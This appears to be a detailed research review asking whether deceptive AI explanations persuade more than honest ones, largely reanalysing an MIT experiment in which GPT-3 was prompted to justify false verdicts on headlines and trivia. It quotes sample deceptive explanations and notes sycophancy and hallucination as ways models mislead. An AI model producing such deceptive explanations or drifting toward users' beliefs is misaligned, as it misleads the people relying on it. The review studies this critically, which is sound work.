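# Do deceptive AI explanations persuade more than honest ones? The evidence

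## What is compared when deceptive and honest AI explanations are tested

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent justification for almost any claim, true or false. Researchers have tested how these justifications affect readers' beliefs, and several report that people change their minds more when the AI argues for a falsehood than when it argues for the truth. The strength of this evidence depends on exactly what the researchers compared.

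*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the MIT Media Lab that used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT, to write honest and deceptive explanations of headlines. One false headline was "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2", about an American organisation that provides reproductive health care, including abortions. For the honest explanation, GPT-3 completed the sentence "This is FALSE because..." with the reason that Planned Parenthood "hasn't said anything about an 'Abort-a-palooza,' according to the organization". For the deceptive one, it completed "This is TRUE because..." with a description of a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with stops in several cities including Raleigh. Participants read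 the text in a box headed "AI Explanation", where it began with TRUE or FALSE in capitals, followed by the reasons without the word "because".

This case contains a false statement, a false label and a false explanation, which can be separated. The headline is the false statement, and it can mislead without any AI comment. "TRUE" is the false label, a verdict on the headline. The bus tour is the false explanation, the reason given for accepting that verdict. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, ranks the three as increasingly sophisticated forms of AI-generated misinformation. Some participants saw only the label, so the experiment can separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict.

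An explanation is false in this sense if its conclusion is false, even if the facts it cites are true. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that blames the climate crisis on vaccine production and cites the use of lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating mixtures). Vaccine makers do use both, but there is no evidence that either emits significant amounts of greenhouse gases.

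The MIT researchers separately checked every text for logical validity, meaning that the reasons, if true, would establish the label. They marked the deceptive bus-tour text invalid, since a tour for one campaign does not amount to an Abort-a-Palooza on April 2, and they marked the honest text valid. In other pairs, the deceptive text is valid and the honest one is not. One true headline was about plans by Newsmax, a conservative American news channel, to expand. The deceptive text flatly denied that the company had any such plans, which would settle the question if it were true. The honest text said only that Newsmax had supported Trump and hired his former campaign manager, and neither fact shows that it was expanding.

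### Deceptive, mistaken and honest explanations

Danry and colleagues define deceptive explanations as attempts to justify calling true information false, or false information true. That definition is broad enough to cover an AI that simply gets something wrong, and when they told participants afterwards that some of the feedback had been deceptive, they had in mind texts much like a language model's accidental fabrications. From here on, this report calls an explanation deceptive only if it gives reasons for a false conclusion and the AI produced it because someone instructed or trained it to argue for that conclusion. The bus-tour text qualifies because the researchers gave GPT-3 the word TRUE and asked for the rest. This definition doesn't require GPT-3 to have had an intention of its own.

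A mistaken explanation also gives reasons for a false conclusion, but nobody asked for the falsehood. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Planned Parenthood announced an Abort-a-Palooza, and it answers yes and describes a bus tour. The model may have made the facts up (hallucination) or drifted towards what the user already seemed to believe (sycophancy). Its answer could be identical to the deceptive text, in which case the reader could not tell them apart.

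The measured effect of deceptive explanations is only indirect evidence about the effect of mistaken ones. A model instructed to deceive will argue the false side of any statement, including those it would otherwise have judged correctly. Genuine mistakes cluster on topics where the model is weak, and readers may well be weak on those topics too.

Honest explanations give reasons for a true conclusion. In the MIT experiment, the same model wrote both the honest and the deceptive explanations on request, from the same kind of prompt. An honest explanation can still contain factual errors. For example, the honest explanation for a true headline about NATO's demand that Russia stop its "nuclear saber rattling" called Jens Stoltenberg the alliance's deputy secretary-general, when he was its secretary-general. The explanation still counts as honest because it argues for the correct side.

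### What an experiment needs

The statements must have a known answer. Without one there is no telling which explanation is the deceptive one, and this is why researchers use trivia and checkable headlines for the purpose. Whether abortion should be legal is no use here, though whether an organisation announced an event on a given date is fine. Everything hangs on the answer key. The MIT set contains the trivia statement "The black box in a plane is black", which is false, since manufacturers paint flight recorders bright orange. An illustration in the 2024 preprint gives the statement as true, and with that one change the text about orange paint becomes the deceptive explanation and the text about matte black becomes the honest one. (The full list of test items has it the right way round.)

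The test also has to assign the persuader's side at random. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran live quizzes in which people chose between two answers while chatting with a persuader, either another person or a language model. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to steer towards the right answer or the wrong one, and only the persuader saw the assignment. If the persuaders had picked their own side, they might have lied mainly on obscure questions, where almost any advice is persuasive, and told the truth on easy ones. Deceptive arguments would then have looked strong because of the questions they were used on.

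Last, a test needs a record of what people believed beforehand, or of what they would have believed without any persuasion. The MIT researchers had participants rate each statement on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True") and read the AI's feedback. Participants could then revise their rating, with the slider starting at their earlier answer. Liu and colleagues instead used a comparison group, chosen at random, that answered the quiz with no persuader.

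A first rating shows how far each person moved, but someone who has just committed to an answer may hesitate to abandon it. The MIT study also had no group that rated everything twice without AI feedback, so it can't show how much people would have changed their ratings anyway. Using a separate comparison group avoids both problems but yields only averages, so it can show that a persuader made a group less accurate without showing whose minds changed.

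### How researchers put numbers on persuasion

*Belief change* is the difference between a person's rating before the AI's message (*b*) and their rating after it (*a*). Its unsigned and signed forms can give quite different results from the same data. Unsigned belief change is |*a* − *b*|, the size of the change in either direction. Signed belief change also records the direction. One convention counts movement towards the AI's label as positive, so signed belief change is *a* − *b* when the label is TRUE and *b* − *a* when the label is FALSE.

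If a participant rates the Abort-a-Palooza headline 2.0, reads about the bus tour and moves to 3.5, the unsigned and signed changes are both 1.5. Another participant starts at 3.0, finds the bus tour suspicious and drops to 2.0. The unsigned change is then 1.0, but the signed change is −1.0 because the explanation backfired. If half of all readers went up by one point and half went down by one, the average unsigned change would be 1.0 and the average signed change zero. This matters for the MIT experiment because Danry and colleagues compare deceptive with honest explanations on the unsigned measure, which counts a shift away from what a deceptive explanation argues the same as an equal shift toward it.

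Some researchers instead count a change in belief as positive when the belief becomes more accurate. This gives the same sign as the other convention for honest explanations but the opposite sign for deceptive ones, so readers have to check which convention a study uses.

In quizzes, where people pick an answer instead of moving a slider, persuasion can be measured by *compliance*, the share of questions on which people choose the answer the persuader argued for. This measure is easy to misread because it includes people who would have chosen that answer anyway. For example, if 80 out of 100 people would get a two-choice question right unaided, compliance would be 80% for an honest persuader and 20% for a deceptive one, even if neither changed anyone's mind.

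The *control condition* corrects for this. In it, people answer the same questions without any persuader, as the solo quiz-takers did in the study by Liu and colleagues. If they are right 80% of the time, the effect of honest persuasion is the amount by which compliance exceeds 80%, and the effect of deceptive persuasion is the amount by which it exceeds 20%. Because these baselines differ, raw compliance rates for the two kinds of persuasion shouldn't be compared directly.

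*Discernment* is how much more people believe true statements than false ones. If participants give true headlines an average belief rating of 3.8 and false ones 2.3, their discernment is 1.5 points. An AI that raises both averages by half a point makes people more credulous but does not change their discernment. Deceptive explanations reduce discernment by raising belief in false headlines and lowering belief in true ones.

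*Preregistration* means depositing a dated plan, before collecting data, that says what the researchers will test and how. This keeps them from later presenting whichever comparison came out well as the one they had planned. Danry and colleagues preregistered their analysis, but they mark the comparison of deceptive with honest explanations "not preregistered". Liu and colleagues list five preregistered questions, which compare language models with human persuaders or persuaded quiz-takers with the control condition. None compares deceptive with truthful persuasion. The results on that point may still be right, but because the researchers did not commit to the comparison in advance, a replication would be more useful than usual.

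### Three claims that are easy to run together

A statement such as "AI lies are persuasive" can mean at least three things, each with its own test.

| Claim | What researchers must compare | In the Abort-a-Palooza case |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive explanations work at all | Belief after the explanation, against belief before it or without any AI | Ratings after "TRUE" and the bus tour, against the first ratings |
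| They work better than a bare false label | The false label with reasons, against the same label without them | "TRUE" and the bus tour, against "TRUE" alone |
| They work better than honest explanations | Reasons for the false side, against reasons for the true side | "TRUE" and the bus tour, against "FALSE" and the denial |

It is least surprising that deceptive explanations work at all, since people sometimes follow bad advice when it sounds plausible. The comparison with a bare label tests whether giving reasons makes a false claim more persuasive. If a false "TRUE" label misleads people just as much on its own, the explanation does not add to the deception, and warnings should be about false labels instead of deceptive explanations.

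The claim in the last row, that deceptive explanations beat honest ones, is the one at issue. It is much stronger than the other claims and does not follow from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bare false label moves people by 0.5 points, a deceptive explanation by 0.8 and an honest explanation by 1.2. The deceptive explanation then persuades people more than the bare label does, but less than the honest explanation. Now suppose that the bare false label and the deceptive explanation both move people by 0.8 points, while the honest explanation moves them by 0.4. The deceptive explanation is then more persuasive than the honest one, but its reasons add nothing to the effect of the false label. If a bare *true* label also moves people by 0.4, the whole gap between the two explanations comes from their labels.

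To tell these cases apart, an experiment needs all four kinds of feedback: true and false labels, each with and without reasons. The MIT experiment has all four. In listing their study's contributions, Danry and colleagues say in one sentence that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than both bare false labels and honest explanations. These are two findings from separate analyses, though a reader could easily take them for one.

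Another difficulty in comparing deceptive and honest explanations remains even with random assignment. If researchers use the same headline for both, the explanations move belief in opposite directions. The deceptive explanation about the bus tour raises belief in the Abort-a-Palooza, and the honest denial lowers it. If researchers instead compare explanations that move belief in the same direction, they have to use different statements, because an honest explanation can raise belief only when the headline is true. People who doubted the Abort-a-Palooza from the start also have more room on the scale to raise their ratings than to lower them, and measuring shifts in log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability a person gives the statement) instead of plain ratings can reverse which of two shifts counts as larger.

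## Reasons to expect lies, or truths, to persuade more

There are reasonable arguments for expecting either lies or truths to persuade more. Most predate language models, and Danry and colleagues use two of them to interpret their own experiment.

### The case for lies

A liar has more material to persuade with than an honest person, because a liar can use whichever facts help and invent the rest. *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* (Acerbi, 2019) gives this as one reason misinformation spreads. Misinformation has the advantage of "not being constrained by reality", so people can make it more appealing and memorable than real information. This doesn't have to be deliberate, since hoax sites that publish dull inventions will attract few readers and tend to disappear.

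Acerbi collected 260 prominent articles from 26 websites known for hoaxes and false news, and coded them for seven kinds of content that tend to help stories spread. At least one kind appeared in 86% of the articles. Intense social dealings such as cheating or gossip appeared in 50% and celebrities, mostly politicians, in 48%, but both are also common in ordinary news. Threats appeared in 28% and disgusting material in 15%. Acerbi didn't code any true news for comparison, so these figures can't show that false stories have more of this content than true ones. They also don't measure whether anyone believed the articles.

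The argument from invention also holds only when both people argue for the same conclusion. The one who may make things up can then always do at least as well, because they can also use everything available to the other. But deceptive and honest explanations argue for opposite conclusions. Someone who claims that flight recorders are black can invent a paint regulation but can't use the photographs of orange ones. Lies persuade more only if the best invention for the false side looks better to the reader than the best real evidence for the true side, and that depends on what the reader knows. An honest language model also doesn't always stick to the facts, as GPT-3's mistake about Jens Stoltenberg's job shows.

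Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations probably did better because of their novelty and emotional content. They rely on *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 rumour cascades (chains of retweets that start from one post) on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories. False ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after controlling for the posting account's age, activity and following, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. To measure novelty, Vosoughi and colleagues compared rumours with what their retweeters had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from this earlier material, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

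This is good evidence that false news is more novel and travels further, though Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim that the novelty causes the retweets. It is weak evidence about belief, because people share stories that amuse or outrage them without necessarily believing them. Replies to true stories also contained more language of trust than replies to false ones.

The Twitter analysis also compares different stories. In the MIT experiment, every headline had both an honest and a deceptive explanation, so the headline's novelty favours neither, and any advantage would have to come from the explanations. Danry and colleagues compared the two sets of explanations for word count, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, and found no significant differences. A sentiment score doesn't measure surprise, so the novelty of the explanations may still have played a part, but this is a guess. On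 a Bayesian view, a message that conflicts with someone's beliefs should shift them more than one that agrees, whether or not it is true, and this could easily be mistaken for an effect of novelty.

In *Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), people watched videos of others lying or telling the truth. They were more likely to share the lies, even with an incentive to share truthful videos, and other people were more likely to believe a video if someone had shared it. Sharing therefore gives lies an advantage, but that advantage doesn't apply to an explanation that a chatbot gives to a single user.

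### The copier experiment

People may also respond to the presence of a reason and pay little attention to its content. The usual evidence is a field experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter asked 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York to let the experimenter go first. Some heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which Langer and colleagues called *placebic* information. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share of people who agreed.

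| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but made no difference for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script (someone gives a reason, so say yes) until a request would inconvenience them, and only then consider what the reason says.

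Popular retellings tend to report only the top row. Each small-favour figure also comes from only 15 or 16 people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that the 33-point effect of an empty reason on small favours has a standard error of 14 points (roughly how far off the estimate would typically be by chance). The theory requires a larger effect for small favours than for large ones, and that difference is 33 points with a standard error of 19. With both sizes of favour pooled, 37.5% of people agreed after hearing no reason and 50% after hearing an empty one, a difference of 12.5 points, which is barely more than one standard error.

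Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copying-machine experiment with different reasons. In her first study, with 82 people, "because I don't want to wait" got less agreement than "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so people must have been listening to the content. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. Gelman points out that Folkes used different conditions and wording, so this wasn't an exact replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That summarizes their own table fairly, but it is a much weaker claim than saying any reason will do.

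Danry and colleagues cite the two papers, along with a later test of placebic explanations from machines, as evidence that even poor explanations can affect what people do and believe. The small-favour result supports this claim for actions, but Folkes found evidence against it. Both studies measured whether people gave up their place at a copier, which is very different from deciding that a headline is true. Even if the effect were well established, it wouldn't make lies *more* persuasive than truths. If any reason is enough to persuade people, deceptive and honest explanations should work equally well, and both should persuade more than a label alone.

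### The case for truth

True claims usually leave evidence behind. If Newsmax really is planning to expand, there may be job adverts, interviews and contracts, and these will be consistent with one another without anyone arranging it. Someone who denies the plans has to explain this evidence away or hope the reader hasn't seen it. A made-up story has to be consistent with itself and with what the reader already knows, and each extra detail is another chance for a contradiction. There may be a sign of this limit even on hoax sites, where only about 5% of the articles Acerbi coded involved anything supernatural in the usual sense. He suggests that misinformation may need to keep some credibility.

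How much this helps depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has seen an orange flight recorder on the news will probably doubt an explanation that says the recorders are painted matte black, but someone who has never seen one would have to look up the color.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a stronger version of the argument. It describes a game in which two AI agents argue about the answer to a question and a human judge decides who wins. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The intuition is that every part of a liar's case has to hold up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw and show it to the judge. If the claim is right, each agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

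That is a conjecture, and it depends on both sides arguing well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) describes it as a hypothesis about "the limit of optimal debate". The paper also notes that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy in earlier experiments with people. In its own version, the judge can question the debaters, who can quote evidence.

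Refuting a lie can also take far more work than telling it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework assumed the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows much more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. So whether a lie is easier to refute than to defend depends partly on the rules of the debate. The MIT experiment had no debate, and participants read one message and had to find any flaws in it themselves.

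### How well people lie to strangers

Most people expect the truth to be more persuasive than lies. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) measured this expectation in *Why Don't People Lie More?* (*Economic Journal*) and then tested whether it was right. They first described three everyday scenes to 1,011 Americans and asked whether the listener would believe a statement if it was true, and if it was a lie. In one scene, a used-car buyer asks whether the seller's dog ever rode in the car. 46% of respondents thought the buyer would believe a truthful "no", and 27% thought the buyer would believe a false one. The figures were 87% and 68% for praise of a friend's writing, and 98% and 71% for praise of a friend's cooking.

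For the main test, 100 students at the University of California San Diego each recorded two 30-second videos. In one, they described a real news event from a *New York Times* headline and picture on their screen. In the other, the screen was blank and they could make up an event. The students earned $10 if a viewer believed they were describing real news, so they had the same reason to be convincing both times. They also predicted how many of ten viewers each video would convince, with a bonus for accuracy.

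The receivers were 193 people recruited online. Each watched 20 of the 200 videos, knowing that half of the full set were false, and earned $5 if their judgment of one randomly chosen video was correct.

| | Senders' prediction | Receivers who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| True videos | 67% | 56% |
| False videos | 51% | 52% |

On average, senders were about right in predicting how well their lies would do, but too optimistic about their true videos. Of the 100 senders, 62 expected their true video to do better and 22 expected their false one to. They had some idea which true videos would work, since each extra 10 points of predicted success went with 2.4 more points of actual success. Their predictions for the false videos showed no such relationship.

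Gneezy and Serra-Garcia describe truths and lies as similarly persuasive in this experiment. Truths had a four-point advantage, part of which could come from receivers who remembered the real events. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that human lies are generally more persuasive than truths.

In a final experiment, 276 other students chose whether to lie or tell the truth in a video. When either paid $10 if a receiver believed it, 94% chose the truth. When a successful lie paid $20 instead, 67% chose the truth. But when the payments were guaranteed, $20 for a lie and $10 for the truth, only 18% did. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people tell the truth partly because they think it is more persuasive.

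That may be so, but the payments make it hard to tell how much this belief matters. At the success rates senders had predicted in the earlier experiment, a lie was worth $10.20 on average and the truth $6.70, so someone who cared only about average earnings should have lied. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia reconcile their explanation with these figures by adding risk aversion and a moral reluctance to lie. Lying also gained people only about $3.50 on average when they had to be believed, but a certain $10 when they didn't. The larger gain could explain some of the extra lying.

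These results may not fully carry over to AI. Receivers judged whether a stranger had made up a news event; they didn't start with their own answer and then hear reasons to change it. The human liars also had to improvise, which Gneezy and Serra-Garcia acknowledge may be harder than describing a real event, whereas GPT-3 produced both kinds of text in the same way.

### What to expect from AI explanations

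| If this is right | Deceptive explanations, compared with honest ones, should be | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Liars can invent the best evidence | More persuasive | The gap is widest on obscure topics and shrinks if the AI may cite only true facts |
| Lies are more novel | More persuasive | The gap disappears between explanations that readers find equally surprising |
| Any reason will do | Equally persuasive | Both beat a bare label, and invalid reasons work as well as valid ones |
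| Truth has more evidence behind it | Less persuasive | The honest advantage grows when readers know the topic or can look things up |
| Lies are easier to refute than to defend | Less persuasive if someone competent argues back | A single unanswered message tests nothing |
| People can't tell lies from truths | About equally persuasive | Readers who feel sure they can spot a lie do little better than the rest |

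More than one of these reasons can apply. A deceptive explanation of an obscure headline might persuade more than an honest one because the reader knows nothing that contradicts it, but persuade less over a longer conversation as the reader asks for details that the AI has to make up. Experiments with single messages and experiments with live conversations could then have opposite results and both be correct.

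## Ratings before and after a single AI explanation: news headlines and trivia

The MIT experiment is the main source of the claim that deceptive AI explanations persuade more than honest ones. Its published tables are detailed enough to estimate how much of the effect comes from the explanations and how much from the labels.

### How the researchers made and tested the explanations

Danry and colleagues began with 40 true and false headlines. They gave GPT-3 twelve example explanations picked at random from LIAR-PLUS, a public dataset of short statements with reasons drawn from the verdicts of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. GPT-3 then wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline. A program ranked these, favouring texts that were close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words, and the researchers kept the top-ranked ones. After instruction from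 a professional fact-checker, each researcher separately checked the texts for truth and logical validity. They then discarded more texts, partly at random, to roughly balance valid and invalid explanations. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. They made 28 pairs for trivia statements in the same way, starting from an online true-or-false quiz.

The researchers wanted to see what deceptive explanations could do "even when at their best". But the program didn't select for persuasiveness, and some of the texts it kept are poor. For a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce, the deceptive explanation was a garbled quotation about Hillary Clinton serving "the third term of Obama". A deceptive trivia explanation gave the width of the moon as 2,159,000 kilometres, about 600 times the real figure.

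The honest explanations also have weaknesses. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the honest explanation was only that "Biden was in Poland in March". The deceptive explanation, that he had never visited troops there, only troops in Germany who might go to Poland, sounds better informed. The researchers coded 14 of the 28 headline explanations in each set as logically valid, so neither set was more logical overall. Still, because each headline had only one honest and one deceptive explanation, some of the difference between the two kinds could reflect which texts GPT-3 happened to write well.

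The participants were Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of the 589 who rated headlines, 289 saw only the AI's label and 300 saw the label with an explanation. Of the 610 who rated trivia, 299 saw only the label and 311 also saw an explanation. Each participant rated 20 statements and received both honest and deceptive feedback, in roughly equal amounts. This made the AI much less reliable than the chatbots people normally use.

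### How far people changed their ratings

Danry and colleagues measured unsigned belief change among the 300 people who saw explanations of headlines.

| | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| True headlines | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Ratings moved about three-quarters further after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, for both kinds of headline. The differences amount to 7% and 10% of the length of the 1-to-5 scale. Both are statistically significant (p = 0.003 for false headlines and p < 0.0001 for true ones), but whether an explanation was deceptive accounts for only 2% of the variation in belief change on false headlines and 4% on true ones. The rest comes from differences between people, headlines and individual texts, along with chance, so the average gap would be a poor guide to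 how any one person would react to any one explanation.

The p-values may be too low. Danry and colleagues rightly accounted for the similarity between ratings of the same headline, but the stimulus list contains only 11 false headlines and 17 true ones, and the usual correction tends to understate uncertainty with so few headlines. Part of the gap may also arise because people who start near the right answer have more room to move away from it than towards it.

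### What explanations add to labels

A regression table in the preprint by Danry and colleagues shows people's final ratings, which belief change alone does not. Its baseline, 1.68, is the average final rating of a false headline with a correct label. Adding the relevant coefficients to the baseline gives the other averages. For a false headline with a deceptive explanation, the average is 1.68 − 0.07 + 0.71 + 0.32 = 2.64.

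| Feedback | Final rating of false headlines | Final rating of true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| False label only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

After honest explanations, people's discernment was 2.16 points. After deceptive ones it was −0.28, so they found the false headlines slightly *more* believable than the true ones. This is a large effect for one short message. Still, people who read deceptive explanations leaned towards "false" on both kinds of headline, with average ratings below 3, the middle of the scale.

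Labels alone account for about 70% of the difference in ratings between deceptive and honest explanations, for both false and true headlines. On false headlines, a false label without an explanation left ratings 0.71 points higher than a correct label did, compared with a difference of 1.03 points when explanations were included. On true headlines, the differences were 1.01 and 1.41 points. Adding deceptive reasons to a false label moved the average rating another 0.25 points in the wrong direction, and adding honest reasons to a correct label moved it in the right direction by 0.07 points on false headlines and 0.15 on true ones.

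These effects are smaller than the ones Danry and colleagues report in their text. They write that false labels lower belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and that deceptive explanations lower it by a further 0.72. Both numbers are interaction terms, which measure how much an effect differs between two cases. A false label raises belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Its effect on true headlines is 1.72 points lower, so it reduces belief in them by 1.01 points. Similarly, the 0.32 they report for deceptive explanations of false headlines is the difference between a 0.25-point rise from deceptive explanations and a 0.07-point fall from honest ones. Deceptive explanations seem to add about a quarter of a point to the effect of false labels here.

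The final ratings also hint at the direction of the changes, which the unsigned measure ignores. For false headlines, the average final ratings after honest and deceptive explanations were 1.03 points apart. If both groups started from the same average rating, as random assignment should ensure, their average changes must add up to 1.03, counting movement towards the AI's label as positive and movement away from it as negative. The unsigned changes add up to 1.07, so nearly all the movement must have been towards the label. For true headlines, the signed changes add up to 1.41 and the unsigned changes to 1.48.

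The share of the deceptive advantage that comes from the reasons can then be estimated. On false headlines, reasons added 0.25 points to the effect of a false label and 0.07 to the effect of a correct one, so they widened the gap by 0.18. On true headlines, they widened it by 0.10. The total gaps were 0.29 and 0.40, so labels alone would have produced about 0.11 and 0.30. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people who saw only labels started from the same ratings as those who saw explanations, and because the small differences involved are uncertain. But it suggests that for true headlines, most of the advantage of deceptive explanations comes from their false labels. Danry and colleagues could test this directly by comparing belief change after false and correct labels among people who saw only labels, but they report that comparison only for people who saw explanations.

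### Valid and invalid reasons

Danry and colleagues also tested whether deceptive explanations persuade more when they are logically valid. They report that invalid explanations led to lower belief in false headlines than valid ones (−0.35, p = 0.02), with no significant difference for true headlines. They conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them from deceptive AI.

The −0.35 is another interaction term. According to the same table, people rated false headlines 2.58 after valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 after invalid ones, so the actual difference is 0.23. Danry and colleagues say they used only the 6,000 ratings from people who saw explanations, but the table lists 11,780, the total from everyone who rated headlines. If the table is right, about half the data came from people who never read the explanations and so couldn't have reacted to their logic.

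The comparison also involves different headlines. Only four of the 11 false headlines had a valid deceptive explanation, and the other seven had an invalid one. The seven included "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" and the one about the Obamas' divorce, in which Barack Obama also announces that he is gay. One of the four was about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and then delete it. People may have found the seven harder to believe regardless of the explanation. A better test would give the same headline a valid explanation for some readers and an invalid one for others.

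In a post hoc analysis, Danry and colleagues used GPT-4 to give each claim in the deceptive explanations two scores from 0 to 1. One estimated how likely people were to think the claim was true, and the other how likely they were to think it supported the label. Deceptive explanations with higher support scores raised belief in false headlines more (by 1.26 points across the full range of the score, p < 0.001), while the truth scores had no significant effect. That fits the idea that a relevant-sounding reason matters more than a believable one. For true headlines, though, the effect of the support score is only −0.10 once the interaction term is included. The scores are also GPT-4's estimates of what readers would think, and the researchers did not check them against actual readers in this experiment.

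### Knowledge, trust and reflection

In the published paper, Danry and colleagues warn that people who think they know a topic "might even be more susceptible to believing false news headlines" when an AI gives deceptive explanations. They base this on a coefficient of 0.18 (p = 0.02) for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge. But this is also an interaction term, so it must be added to the other effects of knowledge in the model. For false headlines with deceptive explanations, the total is −0.11 − 0.07 − 0.05 + 0.18 = −0.05, which means that people who said they knew more believed these headlines very slightly less.

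With honest explanations the corresponding figure is −0.18, so knowledge seems to help less when the explanation is deceptive, but that doesn't mean it makes people more gullible. On true headlines, more knowledgeable participants stayed closer to the truth than others after a deceptive explanation, by 0.21 points per standard deviation.

People with more trust in AI followed false labels more closely, but this difference was no larger when the labels came with explanations. Participants answered the trust questions after the rating task, so some may have reported more trust because they had found the AI convincing. Danry and colleagues also gave everyone three questions from the cognitive reflection test, which has tempting wrong answers that people can avoid by stopping to think. Participants' scores made no significant difference to how much false labels or deceptive explanations affected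 their headline ratings.

### Trivia

Danry and colleagues describe the trivia results in the supplementary part of their preprint. The same calculation gives these final ratings:

| Feedback | Final rating of false trivia | Final rating of true trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| Honest explanation | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| False label only | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Deceptive explanation | 3.47 | 2.25 |

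False labels influenced belief in trivia more than belief in headlines. Compared with correct labels, they raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true trivia by 1.38. After a false label, people on average leaned towards the wrong answer on both kinds of statement.

For trivia, one of the two domains that Danry and colleagues tested, the experiment provides no good evidence that deceptive explanations mislead people more than a false label alone. The coefficient for a deceptive explanation of false trivia is 0.01 (p = 0.94), compared with 0.32 for false headlines. For true trivia, adding deceptive explanations lowered the average rating by 0.18 points, and the corresponding test was also not significant (p = 0.19).

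The paper suggests that people care less about trivia and therefore need less persuading. People may also have so little idea of the answer that they accept the label. Someone who has never thought about how many points a K is worth in Scrabble has no reason to doubt "TRUE", whereas most Americans will have some sense of whether a headline about Joe Biden is plausible. People's ratings of their own knowledge partly support this. On a five-point scale, they averaged 2.25 for false trivia and 2.71 for false headlines. But the averages for true trivia and true headlines were both 2.28, so a difference in knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

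The difference between headlines and trivia may also be partly due to chance. The coefficients for false statements differ by 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.19 if the two groups' errors are independent. A gap this large could easily arise even if explanations worked equally well in both domains. The trivia result is a good reason not to generalise from the headlines, but it doesn't establish that explanations work only on news.

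It is also unclear whether deceptive explanations moved average trivia ratings more than honest ones, because Danry and colleagues don't report the averages before the explanations. False trivia averaged 2.27 after honest explanations and 3.47 after deceptive ones, so deceptive explanations moved the average further only if it started below 2.87. For true trivia, they moved it further only if it started above about 3.08.

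The published version by Danry and colleagues describes the trivia statements in its methods section, but its results and discussion cover only headlines. The trivia numbers are in the appendix tables, so a reader of the main text would not learn that explanations added nothing in that half of the experiment.

### Errors in the tables and the answer key

The column headings in one appendix table are almost certainly wrong, and they could lead readers to think that the missing trivia comparison exists. The table lists belief-change results under "News Headlines" (a difference of 0.29) and "Trivia Items" (0.40), but in the text, Danry and colleagues give these as the results for false and true headlines, respectively. The columns cover 2,336 and 3,664 ratings, a total of 6,000, which is exactly what 300 people rating 20 headlines each would produce. The trivia group alone would have produced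 6,220. The first column also contains 39% of the ratings, which matches the share of headlines that were false.

A second table has a more serious problem, because one of its columns is supposed to predict ratings from 1 to 5 but has a baseline of 0.35. This column is also headed "Trivia Items" and covers 6,000 ratings, which again suggests that it contains the headline data. The values would make sense if they were signed changes in ratings. Honest explanations would then have moved people 0.35 points towards the truth on false headlines and 0.53 on true ones, while deceptive explanations would have moved them 0.44 and 0.67 points away from it. The advantage of deceptive explanations would be only 0.09 and 0.14 points, about a third of the published figures.

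But this reading conflicts with the final ratings. Both could be correct only if people's first ratings were already less accurate on the headlines that later got a deceptive explanation, and random assignment should have prevented that. The raw ratings are public, so a reanalysis could settle the question. Until then, the size of the deceptive advantage is less certain than the published p-values suggest.

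The participant numbers in the preprint by Danry and colleagues are also inconsistent, with 1,192 people passing an attention check but 1,199 in the analysis groups. Seven extra people would hardly change the results.

There are also mistakes in the trivia. Besides the mix-up over the black box in the preprint's illustration, the full list has problems of its own:

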